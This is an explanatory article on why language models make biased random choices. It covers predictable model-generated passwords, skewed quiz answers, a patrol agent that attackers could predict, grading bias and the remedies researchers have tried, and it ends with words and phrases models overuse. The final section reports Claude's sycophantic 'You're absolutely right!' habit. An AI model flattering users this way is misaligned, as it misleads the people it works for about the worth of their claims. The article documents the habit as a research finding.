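Ordinary training gives a model little reason to vary its answers. Suppose reinforcement learning gives every number from 1 to 10 the same reward. A model that always answers 7 then gets as much reward as one that chooses each number equally often. If the reward for 7 is even slightly higher, say 1.01 instead of 1.00, always answering 7 gives the highest average reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this narrowing follows from maximising average reward, which would explain why it persists even when developers tune the training carefully. Preference training may narrow the choice further, since raters tend to prefer familiar text.

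This argument cannot explain the damage that supervised fine-tuning does, because that stage has no reward signal. A model that imitates examples should learn to spread its answers if the examples are spread. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose et al., 2026) tested this by fine-tuning 12 post-trained models on requests for random numbers, with answers that a program had drawn from the requested distribution. On kinds of distribution that were not in the training data, the error typically fell to between a half and a quarter of its previous level, though many models got worse at arithmetic. Imitation therefore does not have to narrow a model's choices, and the more likely cause is that ordinary fine-tuning data seldom shows the same request with many different answers in the right proportions.

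The same applies to reinforcement learning. Arabi and colleagues had their model answer each request 64 times, then rewarded answers that came up too rarely among the 64 and penalised those that came up too often. This cut the error on unfamiliar kinds of distribution by 36%. For the coin that should land on heads 0.5% of the time, the probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%. Models of this type can evidently learn to sample better, but this is not an objective of standard training.

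### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. Jang and colleagues tried ten prompts on GPT-4o with the same five targets as before. They used eight prompts to request one sample per call and two to request the whole distribution at once.

| Prompt | Mean distance from target |
|---|---|
| **One sample per call** | |
| Plain request | 0.52 |
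| Report of the model's past answers, with the target | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions, with the target | 0.48 |
| Report on the past answers of "the assistant" | 0.50 |
| Explanation of the bias and a request to counteract it | 0.52 |
| 20 example answers in the right proportions | 0.50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.43 |
| Explicit procedure for drawing a sample | 0.48 |
| **Whole distribution in one call** | |
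| List of 20 answers | 0.03 |
| Probability of each answer | 0.03 |

The eight sampling prompts did little better than a program that always returns the most likely answer (a distance of 0.54). The distance was below 0.20 in only two of the 40 combinations of prompt and target.

Neither of the two successful prompts requires the model to choose at random. When GPT-4o wrote down probabilities, a separate program drew the samples. When it wrote a list, it could count out the right proportions, for example by alternating heads and tails. Jang and colleagues compared ten lists for each target and found nearly the same order every time, which independent random draws would not produce. A list of one answer was as biased as an ordinary reply, but lists of five were already within 0.20 of the target. Zhao and colleagues found that most models fail when they write 1,000 values in one reply, but that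 is far harder than counting out 20 answers among at most five options.

GPT-4o could describe these targets mostly by repeating the proportions stated in the prompt, so they make description look easier than it often is. Arabi and colleagues set a harder task, in which a model has to work out the distribution from a formula. Their small model could usually name the distribution and its parameters, but the probabilities it wrote out were as inaccurate as its samples.

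### A test on opinion surveys

Survey questions are a better test, because the correct distribution is not in the prompt. Some researchers simulate surveys by describing an imaginary respondent in the prompt, asking a language model for that person's answer, and combining the answers of many such respondents. Jang and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o on 100 five-point questions from Pew Research Center surveys. They used 100 imaginary respondents, described by race, sex, age, education, income and political party.

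People who share all six characteristics still disagree with one another, but GPT-4o showed little of this variety. When Jang and colleagues repeated 100 combinations of respondent and question 50 times each, GPT-4o gave the same answer every time for 57 of them. Over the full set of questions, its combined answers had a mean distance of 0.46 from the real survey results.

They then asked GPT-4o to estimate the distribution of the public's answers directly, with one call per question and no imaginary respondents. The mean distance fell to 0.22. Imaginary respondents based on the actual people who had answered each question still gave a distance of 0.48. Even on the 25 questions where direct estimates were least accurate, their distance was 0.34, against 0.49 for imaginary respondents. Direct estimates were also more accurate with three smaller open models.

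A distance of 0.22 is still a large error, and researchers cannot check the estimate for a population that nobody has surveyed.

Some simulations need an individual answer from each respondent, so they can't use a single description. For these, Jang and colleagues used a program to randomly vary the order of the options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the respondent's description. This lowered the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. The extra variety came from the program, which chose prompts at random and so got different answers from an otherwise predictable model. This only partly corrects the error, because each respondent's answers still depend on the model's preferences.

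### Why step-by-step reasoning does not help

One of the eight failed prompts gave GPT-4o a standard method for drawing a sample. The model was to pick a random number u between 0 and 1 and use it to choose the answer. For the 70/30 target, it was to answer A if u was below 0.7 and B otherwise.

The method fails because the model has to choose the initial random number, u, itself. In the 200 replies for the 70/30 target, every value of u was between 0.23 and 0.65, so the rule always led to A. A fair generator would have gone above 0.7 in about 30% of calls. GPT-4o's answer followed correctly from u in at least 97% of replies for three of the five targets, but in only 38% and 20% for the other two.

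Reasoning adds some chance, because the program draws every token of the reasoning at random as well as the answer. A model could in principle use this to produce a fair result, but the reasoning did not achieve this in the examples that Gu and colleagues collected. In one, a summary of Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the claim that a random number generator had produced a 3, but the model had no such generator and its final answer was 8.

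In another example, Qwen3-14B used a real pseudo-random formula to choose a letter. It squared 1234 to get 1,522,756, took the middle digits 2275 and divided them by 26. The remainder was 13, which gave the letter m. Every step after the choice of 1234 is fixed, so the letter is only as random as that choice. When Gu and colleagues asked models to choose their own starting numbers, the models favoured certain ones. When a program supplied the random number instead, larger models mostly converted it correctly, which suggests that their main weakness is in choosing the number.

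## What goes wrong when a model's random choices are relied on, and what works instead?

A model's favoured values matter when a choice needs to be hard to guess or evenly spread. Researchers have tested this on passwords, quizzes, security patrols, invented people and grades.

### Passwords

The security company Irregular gave three leading models the prompt "Please generate a password" 50 times each, in a new conversation every time (*Vibe Password Generation*, February 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 returned only 30 different passwords, and one of them, `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w`, came up 18 times.

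All 50 passwords contained L, 9, m, 2, a dollar sign and a hash sign, while most letters of the alphabet never appeared. No password used the same character twice. A random 16-character password drawn from 70 characters avoids repeats only about 16% of the time, so a fair generator would practically never produce 50 passwords in a row without a repeated character.

GPT-5.2 often offered several passwords per reply, so Irregular compared the first one in each. Nearly all of the 50 began with v, and 20 began with the same seven characters, `vQ7!mZ2`. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated a whole password, but 41 of its 50 began with K or k. Gemini 3 Pro warned users not to use its password because servers had processed it, but didn't mention that the password was easy to predict.

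Password-strength calculators rate passwords generated by language models highly. Several, including the one in the password manager KeePass, put a Claude-generated password at about 100 bits of entropy. Their estimates are based only on the string, so they don't reflect how likely a model was to produce it.

Irregular estimated the real strength from the 50 Claude passwords. A character drawn fairly from 70 (26 capitals, 26 small letters, 10 digits and 8 symbols) has log₂ 70 = 6.13 bits of entropy. Of Claude's passwords, 26 began with G, 9 with k, 7 with g, and 2 each with K, T, j and x. The entropy of the first character is therefore:

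H = −0.52 log₂ 0.52 − 0.18 log₂ 0.18 − 0.14 log₂ 0.14 − 4 × 0.04 log₂ 0.04 = 0.49 + 0.45 + 0.40 + 0.74 = 2.08 bits

The same calculation for all 16 positions gives about 27 bits, whereas a password chosen uniformly at random would have 98. An attacker who has stolen a file of weakly protected passwords and can test guesses on it freely could find a 27-bit password in seconds with an ordinary computer, while a 98-bit one would take a supercomputer billions of years.

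Even 27 bits overstates how hard these passwords are to guess. That figure is calculated as if the 16 characters were independent, although the first few largely determine the rest. Entropy also averages over all the passwords, while an attacker starts with the most likely one. If Claude chose evenly among 2²⁷ passwords, a single guess would have a one in 134 million chance of being right. In this sample, guessing `G7$kL9#mQ2&xP4!w` would have been right 36% of the time. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong guesses, which would protect a true 27-bit password but helps little when the first guess is so often right.

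The 36% comes from only 50 requests at a temperature of 0.7. These requests went through a programming interface without the Claude app's standing instructions, so people using the app may see a different rate. At a temperature of 1, the highest Claude allows, the same password came up in 2 of 10 requests.

OpenAI's interface shows some of the model's probabilities, so Irregular could check GPT-5.2 more directly. In one 20-character password, the first character had 2.19 bits of entropy and most of the others had less than 1. The fifteenth character was a 2, which the model had given a probability of 99.7%. The whole password had about 20 bits of entropy, so it could be guessed in roughly a million tries. A uniformly random password of that length would have over 120 bits.

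### Passwords that nobody asked for

Coding agents are programs in which a model writes code and runs commands. They can create a strong password with one command, such as `openssl rand`, which calls a secure random generator. Irregular found that several agents often made up a password instead. Claude Code usually made one up when using Claude Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, it usually ran the command when asked to "generate" a password but made one up when asked to "suggest" one. Google's Gemini-CLI showed the same pattern.

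Developers may not know that an agent has created a password. When an agent sets up a database, for example, the wording of the task can affect how it generates the password. With some agents, a request for a "secure" MariaDB database server often led to a properly random password. A request for a MariaDB server, followed by a request to configure its main user, could lead to one the agent made up. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, also made up a password when it registered an account on the website Hacker News. Irregular gives examples and tendencies but no rates, so it is unclear how common the problem is.

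Some of these passwords have reached public code. Irregular searched the code-sharing site GitHub for `K7#mP9`, which is common in passwords from Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, and `k9#vL`, which is common in those from Gemini 3. It found dozens of results, including test code and setup instructions. Passwords in test code may not protect anything valuable. The OECD's *AI-Generated Passwords Found Predictable and Insecure, Experts Warn*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, classifies the findings as an incident because people may already be using such passwords, but mentions no break-in.

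Irregular advises security teams to replace any password that a model may have made up. It also recommends technical controls that force agents to use a secure generator. Written instructions are a weaker safeguard, since a single word can change what the agent does.

### Quiz answers and invented people

In a fair quiz with four options, each letter should be correct 25% of the time. When Gu and colleagues had Gemini models write multiple-choice questions, the models mostly put the correct answer at C.

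Zhao and colleagues found similar biases even when they asked for the correct answers to be spread evenly across the options. Six models each wrote 1,000 multiple-choice medical questions, one per request, and none spread the answers evenly. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6% of the correct answers at C and only 4.5% at A, while GPT-4o put 46.8% at B and 5.5% at D. A student who knew no medicine could score about 55% on GPT-OSS-120B's questions by always choosing C.

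The bias also affects invented data. Zhao and colleagues asked models for descriptions of a person in a coat, specifying 49.5% men and ethnic groups in the proportions of the US population. GPT-4o made 75% of the people men, while Llama 4 Scout made 97% of them women. GPT-4o described no Hispanic people, against a target of 20%, and made 33.5% of the people Asian, against a target of 6.5%. An image model trained on such data would have no examples of a group that the prompt had requested.

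### A patrol that an attacker can predict

Gu and colleagues also told three Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers on each request. The prompt said that every server should be equally likely to be inspected, so that an attacker who adapts could not exploit the agent's choices. Each model chose a server in 1,024 separate calls.

Suppose the agent inspects server i with probability pᵢ. An attack on that server succeeds whenever the agent is inspecting a different one, so its chance of success is 1 − pᵢ. An attacker who has watched the agent for long enough will choose the server with the smallest pᵢ:

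attacker's success rate = 1 − min(p_A, p_B, p_C, p_D)

The four probabilities add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/4. The agent therefore does best by inspecting all four servers equally often, which limits the attacker's success rate to 75%.

The success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The last two models inspected their least favoured server only about once in 1,024 calls. Chance explains very little of this, because a perfectly fair agent's least inspected server would get about 23% of the 1,024 inspections on average, giving the attacker an apparent success rate of 77%. Gu and colleagues calculated these rates from the inspection counts and staged no attacks.

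### Number preferences in grading

Developers often use one language model to grade the output of another. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, tested whether a preference for certain numbers distorts these grades. They asked five open-weight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters for a random number within the grading scale, with ten differently worded prompts, and averaged the probabilities. Llama-3.1 and Prometheus preferred the highest grades, Gemma-2 preferred both ends of the scale, and Qwen2.5 and Mistral tended towards 1.

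They then used these preferences to correct the grades. For each grade y, they compared the probability under a fair draw, U(y), with the average probability from the random-number prompts, P(y):

B(y) = ln U(y) − ln P(y)

When the model graded a text, the correction added λB(y) to the logit of each grade, where λ sets the correction's strength. Suppose a model grades from 0 to 5 and returns 5 half the time when asked for a random number in that range. A fair draw would return 5 one time in six, so B(5) = ln((1/6)/(1/2)) = ln(1/3) ≈ −1.10. With λ and the temperature both at 1, the correction cuts the weight of grade 5 to a third of its original value before the softmax rescales the probabilities.

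The table shows how closely the grades agreed with those of human graders, averaged over the five models. A rank correlation of 1 means the model ranked the texts in the same order as the human graders.

| Grading task | No correction | Random-number prompt | Random-number prompt with the grading instructions | Placeholder text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.650 | 0.715 | 0.681 |
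| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.581 | 0.617 | 0.628 |
| Coherence of a summary | 0.344 | 0.350 | 0.380 | 0.368 |
| Helpfulness of an answer | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.138 | 0.156 |

The correction usually worked better when the random-number prompt also included the grading instructions, because a model's preferred numbers changed with the task. The largest gain, on sentence similarity, came mostly from Llama, whose correlation rose from 0.07 to 0.47. The average for the other four models rose only from 0.75 to 0.78.

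The correction hardly improved the ranking on helpfulness. Most of the models gave more than half of the answers a 3, while people most often gave the top grade of 4. These models had shown little preference for 3 in the random-number test, so the correction made 3 even more likely.

The last column shows an older method, which measures a model's preferences by having it grade a meaningless placeholder such as "N/A". It did better than both random-number versions on two of the four tasks. Number preferences seem to distort grades, but asking for a random number is not always the best way to measure them. Both corrections require access to the model's probabilities.

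### The available remedies

Raising the temperature does not solve these problems, because it never changes which option the model ranks first. The alternatives have different requirements.

| Remedy | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random generator as a tool | Ability to run code | The model may not call it, or the generator may restart from the same point |
| Random number in the prompt | A program that adds a new number to every request | Small models convert it wrongly |
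| Generator emulated in text | Code and a new starting number in every prompt | Slow, and fails on long calculations |
| Earlier draws in the prompt | Requests made one after another | Each draw depends on the previous ones |
| Description of the distribution | A list of the options, and a program to draw from it | The description may be wrong |
| Random string from the model | A capable model and a long answer | The strings repeat |
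| Further training | Access to the model's weights | Other abilities may suffer |

### Taking the random choice out of the model

A random generator in a computer program starts from a number called the seed and calculates a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always produces the same sequence.

Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python code to generate random digits. The models used Python's standard generator, but the answers were still far from uniform, probably because the isolated environment running the code started every session from the same seed. The results improved when the prompt told the models to set the seed themselves, for example from the current time. Gemini 3.0 Pro did this reliably, while Gemini 2.5 models sometimes failed to do so. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce biased results.

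A clock is also a poor seed for passwords, because an attacker can guess the time. `openssl rand` avoids this by using the operating system's source of randomness. For other uses, Gu and colleagues suggest a generator that keeps its place in the sequence between calls, though they did not test one.

If the model cannot run code, a program can put a random number in the prompt for the model to convert into a choice. In one example, Qwen3-32B was given 0.6394 and had to choose one of seven colours. It multiplied 0.6394 by 7 to get 4.48, rounded down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour, purple.

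This worked well for models above a certain size. Qwen3 models with 4 billion parameters or more passed the statistical test for random digits, and those with 8 billion or more passed for a bell curve. The four larger models all had a p-value of 0.23 for digits, as one would expect if they all converted the same numbers without error.

Gu and colleagues also gave models a seed and the code of a random number generator, and had them work through the calculation in writing. Qwen3-8B got the correct digit 97.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94.3%, but Qwen3-1.7B only 21.3%. To sample from a bell curve, the generator had to produce two numbers in a row, and the models made mistakes multiplying the large numbers in the second step. Because every request still needs a new seed from outside, this method has little advantage over supplying a random number directly.

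Another option is to ask the model for the probability of each answer and have a program draw from those probabilities. This works because models can often describe a distribution that they cannot sample from. One description is enough for any number of draws, but an error in it will affect them all. The method requires a complete list of options, so it suits a choice between four servers better than a request for an original story. Jang and colleagues compared it with a similar method, Verbalized Sampling, on 100 survey questions and found no significant difference in accuracy.

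Some tasks do not require the model to choose. A program can shuffle the answers to a quiz question after the model has written them, or pick the server for a patrol.

Shuffling the options in the prompt is less reliable. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) combined shuffled options with 50 wordings of the request. Of the existing methods tested, this worked best when all options were meant to be equally likely, but it did worse with uneven targets. Shuffling can spread a preference for whichever option is listed third evenly over all the answers, but it gives the model no way to choose one answer 70% of the time.

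### Showing a model its earlier draws

A model that can see its previous answers can try to balance them. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier draws, its digits from 0 to 9 were close to uniform overall. When they showed it only the last draw, it mostly alternated between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2. Neither method worked when the draws were supposed to follow a bell curve.

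Even the balanced sequence was not random, because the model tended to avoid its recent answers. West and Potts found that post-trained models rarely repeat a number within a sequence. This evens out the frequencies but makes the next number easier to guess. Suppose a patrol agent inspects all four servers equally often but never the same one twice in a row. By the formula above, it achieves the ideal 75%, but an attacker who always targets the server just inspected will succeed every time.

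Requesting many values in one reply causes similar problems. When Gu and colleagues asked for 1,024 digits at once, the models often returned the wrong number of digits, and some replies repeated the same pattern every ten digits. The first values in each reply were also biased, so using only those doesn't help. Sequential requests are also slow, because each call has to wait for the previous one to finish.

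### Random strings as seeds

Misaki and Akiba looked for a method that needs nothing from outside the model. Their prompt, String Seed of Thought, tells the model to write a random string and then calculate its choice from it. The prompt doesn't specify the calculation. DeepSeek-R1 often added up the standard code numbers of the characters (K is 75, for example), divided by the number of options, and used the remainder to pick the answer. When the options were supposed to have unequal probabilities, it often used a more complicated formula.

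Adding up the code numbers of many characters can cancel out their individual biases. Suppose each character has a 70% chance of having an odd code number, independently of the others, and an odd total means heads. With one character, the chance of heads is 70%. With two, the total is odd only if exactly one of them is odd, which has a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. With n characters, the total variation distance from a fair coin is ½ × 0.4ⁿ, which is about 0.00005 for ten characters.

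Misaki and Akiba prove a more general version. If M is the number of options and a prime, and dᵢ is the distance from uniform of the remainder that character i leaves when divided by M, then:

TV ≤ ½ √(M − 1) × (2d₁)(2d₂)…(2dₙ)

The distance shrinks as the string gets longer, provided most of the dᵢ are well below ½. This proof assumes the characters are independent.

In their experiments, the prompt greatly improved the results. The table gives results for two uneven targets: a coin with 30% heads and 70% tails, and a set of nine options where one has a probability of 36% and the others 8% each. Each figure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, multiplied by 1,000 and averaged over ten sets of 100 answers. A value of 0 means the distributions are identical.

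| Model | Coin, plain request | Coin, random string | Nine options, plain request | Nine options, random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 117.3 | 9.6 | 290.3 | 34.2 |
| o4-mini-high | 86.1 | 13.1 | 61.6 | 18.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 111.5 | 3.5 | 297.3 | 44.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69.6 | 1.5 | 138.2 | 18.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 109.5 | 2.5 | 260.6 | 11.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two models known for very long reasoning, came close to a real random generator, which scored 1.9 on the coin and 13.7 on the nine options. GPT-4o also improved considerably, although it had failed when Jang and colleagues told it to pick a random number between 0 and 1 and convert that. The model's preference for the middle of the range fully affects a single number, but many small biases can cancel out across a string.

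The method also helped in rock-paper-scissors against ten strong programs that look for patterns in an opponent's moves. Only the programs had access to the full history of each 100-round match. With the random string, the model roughly broke even on average, as a fair random player would. It lost more often when the prompt only told it to choose randomly.

Misaki and Akiba found that models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often get the calculation wrong. Some models also use only the first character, so its bias affects the answer directly. Baldelli and colleagues tested the prompt on models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters and found that it helped only when a model followed the steps reliably.

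### Why two strings can be better than one

The Irregular study points to a more basic weakness, which is that models repeat whole strings. If a model writes the same string in 36% of its replies and always performs the same calculation on it, at least 36% of its choices will be identical, however many characters it adds up.

In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) examined the strings directly by having six models each write 1,000 strings of 16 characters from the 95 printable ASCII characters. All six clearly favoured certain characters. Claude Opus 4.6 used 68 of the 95, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29. Uneven character use alone need not spoil the method, since adding up the characters can even out the bias. Repetition is more serious. In a separate test, Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

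Their alternative is to have the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them character by character. Each comparison gives 1 if the first string's character has the higher code number and 0 otherwise. Take the strings "K7mQ" and "b2#X". K has a lower code number than b, 7 has a higher one than 2, m has a higher one than # and Q has a lower one than X, which gives 0110. This is 6 in binary, and dividing it by 16, the number of possible results, gives 0.375. The model then converts this number into its answer, as it would a number supplied from outside.

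The comparison works because of symmetry. If both characters come independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the higher one, however biased that distribution is. Only ties disturb the balance, because they always count as 0:

P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

If ties occur 10% of the time, for example, the probability of a 1 is 45%.

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on five continuous distributions. The table shows the results for random decimals between 0 and 1, measured by the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap at any cut-off between the share of answers below it and the correct share. With 200 fair draws, the statistic exceeds 0.096 only about 5% of the time.

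| Model | Plain request | One string | Two strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.717 | 0.241 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.332 | 0.373 | 0.082 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.303 | 0.117 | 0.104 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.268 | 0.184 | 0.082 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.272 | 0.162 | 0.089 |

Using two strings gave the best result in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.5 stayed above 0.096 on all five distributions. The comparison also puts the single-string method at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Misaki and Akiba designed it mainly for choosing between listed options.

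The single string did worse than two strings even on quiz questions, which are closer to its original purpose. With a plain request, Qwen3.5-9B put 63.9% of the correct answers at C. One string reduced this to 37.6%, and two strings brought all four letters to between 24% and 26%. When the model had to choose several attributes of an invented person, two strings gave an almost even split between men and women, but only 5% of the coats were brown, compared with a target of 14%.

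The method's weakness is that it assumes the two strings are independent. The model writes both in the same reply, so the first can influence the second. Results improved when Guo and colleagues used strings from a program instead, which again suggests using an outside source of randomness when one is available. They warn against using their method for passwords or other security purposes, because an attacker who knows the prompt could predict the strings.

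### Training models to spread their answers

Developers can also train a model to make better random choices. *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024) fine-tuned Gemma and Llama-2, which had both given the number 5 a probability of over 60%. Afterwards, the models spread their answers much more widely, even with prompt wordings and number ranges not used in training. Without fine-tuning, they would have needed a temperature above 10 to reach the same entropy.

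Ordinary preference training is poorly suited to making a model's random choices more even, because it compares single answers, and 7 is no better or worse than 4 as a random number. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) instead compares groups of answers and marks an evenly spread group as better than an uneven one. Llama 3 heavily favoured 7 before this training, and its answers were much closer to uniform afterwards.

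Baldelli and colleagues found that training on random numbers carried over to new distributions. They also tested their 12 models on 102 everyday requests, such as naming a random city or animal, making each request 100 times. One version of the training, which taught the models the exact probability of every possible next token, raised the share of different answers from 5.8% to 40.1% for Gemma-3-27B and from 10.9% to 49.1% for Qwen3-14B, but lowered it from 36.4% to 18.8% for Llama-3.2-3B. A second version, which taught them to imitate randomly drawn answers, worked about as well but needed roughly ten times as many training steps.

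The benefits for quizzes were smaller. Most models spread the correct answers more evenly, but seven of the 12 wrote fewer usable questions after the first version of the training. General ability improved in some models and declined in others. On a combined score from five short tests, Qwen3-14B rose from 0.68 to 0.72, while GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.33. Arithmetic declined most consistently, possibly because the training examples, which were single numbers without reasoning, taught the models to answer too briefly.

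Jang and colleagues recommend that developers also ask each question many times when they test models.

Training makes most sense when nobody can list the options in advance, as with a request for a random city. Baldelli and colleagues point out that if the distribution is known, an ordinary random generator is exact and uses less computation.

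## Which words and sentence patterns do models overuse?

Current models overuse adjectives that praise without describing, phrases that tell the reader a point is important, and sentences that contrast a thing with something it is not. The exact patterns differ between companies and change with each new version, so a measured rate of overuse means little unless the model and date are reported with it.

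### The Graphite studies

The largest catalogue of models' verbal habits comes from Graphite, a marketing firm. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles published before ChatGPT with 10,000 articles on the same topics from each of nine versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The models wrote from summaries of the human articles, according to *Opus 5.5 любить повторювати користувачам «це важливо»* (Сизов, 2026). Franzen (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* that every model received the same prompt, with no instruction to imitate people or avoid known habits. The results therefore describe each model's default style in web articles and may not apply to fiction or conversation.

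Graphite looked for single words, phrases of two or three words, and "frames", or patterns with a gap of up to three words, such as "why _ matters". It found nearly 13,000 patterns that were common enough to judge and that a model used at least twice as often as the human writers did.

That number is probably higher than the number of separate habits, because one habit counts several times if several overlapping fragments of the same phrase qualify. The pattern "looking ahead the", for example, is evidently a fragment of sentences that begin "Looking ahead, the ...".

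Druck found that 65% of the patterns belonged to only one model family. The cut-off exaggerates this somewhat, because a phrase that Claude uses 2.1 times as often as people and GPT 1.9 times as often would count as Claude's alone. Still, the families are easy to tell apart. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 identified almost perfectly which of the big three AI labs a text came from. They had more trouble naming the exact model when it was new.

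In *'This Matters': Researchers Identify Thousands of New Tells in AI Writing*, Dellinger (2026) advises some skepticism about the results because Graphite sells marketing services. But the firm has published its articles and counts, so other researchers can check them.

The table gives examples from the September study and from the October update, Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026), which added Claude Opus 5.5.

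| Pattern | Model | Overuse ratio | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words** | | | |
| "dependable" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 23 | October 2026 |
| "steady" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | October 2026 |
| "thoughtful" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 9 | October 2026 |
| Intensifiers ("absolutely", "highly") | Gemini | 13 | September 2026 |
| **Set phrases** | | | |
| "this matters" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 116 | October 2026 |
| "looking ahead the" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | October 2026 |
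| "adds another layer" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27 | October 2026 |
| "what comes next" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | October 2026 |
| **Sentence patterns** | | | |
| "less like a _ and more like" | Claude Opus 5 | 105 | September 2026 |
| "is more than a _ it" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 98 | October 2026 |
| "why _ matters" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 92 | October 2026 |
| "rather than simply" | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | October 2026 |
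| Corrective framing ("rather than", "not just") | GPT-6 Astra | 12 | September 2026 |

Graphite's comparison charts include a word or phrase if it appears in at least 250 articles, which is about 2.5% of one model's output. A phrase with a high ratio may therefore appear in only a small share of articles.

### Single words and names

Many of the words that Opus 5.5 overuses express a judgement of something without describing it. For example, a reader who learns that a product is "dependable" and "thoughtful" still knows little about it.

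Newer models mostly no longer overuse "delve", the most famous example of an overused word. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) compared word frequencies in human texts before and after OpenAI's models edited them. "Delve" was at or near the top of the list of words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 added. GPT-5 overused it much less, and later GPT versions removed it from the texts they edited, making it less frequent than in the human originals.

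Other words from that period also became more common in scientific writing. *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) compares recent papers with a projection of earlier trends. "Intricate", "pivotal", "crucial" and "comprehensive" all appeared more often than projected in artificial intelligence, quantitative biology, statistics and medicine. The plainer words "thus" and "hence" fell below the projection in artificial intelligence and statistics. Because these are changes in published papers, they reflect the combined effect of models and the people who use or imitate them.

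Models reuse stock names mainly in fiction, and gemma-3-12b's use of "Elara" is an extreme example. The Graphite studies cover articles and have no figures for names.

### Set phrases

The phrase with the highest ratio in the table is "this matters", which marks a point as important. Opus 5.5 also overuses transitions such as "what comes next". Gemini 3.1 Pro overuses more formal transitions, including "furthermore", and Claude Opus 5 overuses superlatives such as "single most".

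GPT-6 Astra tends to describe "another dimension" of a subject and to soften its claims with "may provide" or "can provide". InternetUA's *Дослідники назвали нові слова й фрази, які можуть видавати текст, написаний ШІ* (2026) reports that Astra uses these softening phrases more than 100 times as often as humans do. Сизов gives the same figure for Astra's corrective sentences instead, so it is unclear which patterns the figure applies to.

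### Punctuation

The em dash, a long dash that sets off part of a sentence, used to be the best-known sign of model text, but it is now a poor sign for the newest models. In Graphite's articles, Claude Opus 5 used 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words, close to the human rate, and Opus 5.5 used 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words. InternetUA reports that Graphite found a fall of 99% and Arena.ai found a fall of 95%.

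GPT-6 Astra's em dash rate is 88% below that of the human articles and 95% below that of GPT-5, so GPT-5 used more than twice as many em dashes as people did. Gemini 3.1 Pro has almost stopped using them. A reader who takes an em dash as proof of AI authorship is now more likely to suspect a human writer than GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Sentence patterns

Some overused patterns are grammatical. Carnegie Mellon University's *Is It Human, or Is It AI?* describes a study in which Reinhart and colleagues asked models to continue extracts from genres such as television scripts and academic articles. The models used present participial clauses, which are built on an "-ing" verb, at 2 to 5 times the human rate. GPT-4o put two in one sentence: "Brian, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." Models also used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs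 or adjectives, at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. The differences were largest in models with post-training.

In the newer Graphite data, the models strongly prefer contrasts. Astra uses corrective framing, describing a subject as "not simply" one thing or recommending one action "rather than" another. Claude writes comparisons of the form "less X, more Y" 82 times as often as the human writers do.

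A model can also replace one contrast with another. According to Сизов, Opus 5.5 now avoids the much-mocked "it's not X, it's Y" but still tends to write "it's more than X, it's Y". A search for the old wording would miss the new one, which serves the same purpose.

These counts all come from English text. Wu and colleagues warn that lists of overused English words transfer poorly to Chinese. Users have complained about contrasts in models' Chinese writing and about connectors meaning "even" and "however", though another user pointed out that people write such contrasts too.

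### Habits of conversation

The best-known conversational habit is Claude's "You're absolutely right!" *Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) traces it to a bug report from July 2025. When Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked whether it should delete some code, the user answered "Yes please". The agent replied "You're absolutely right!", although the user had made no claim that could be right or wrong. By early September, a website was counting how often Claude used the phrase each day. On 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said it had trained the model to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree too readily. By the new year, complaints had shifted to other phrases, but Jadhav notes that this timing does not prove the new model ended the habit.

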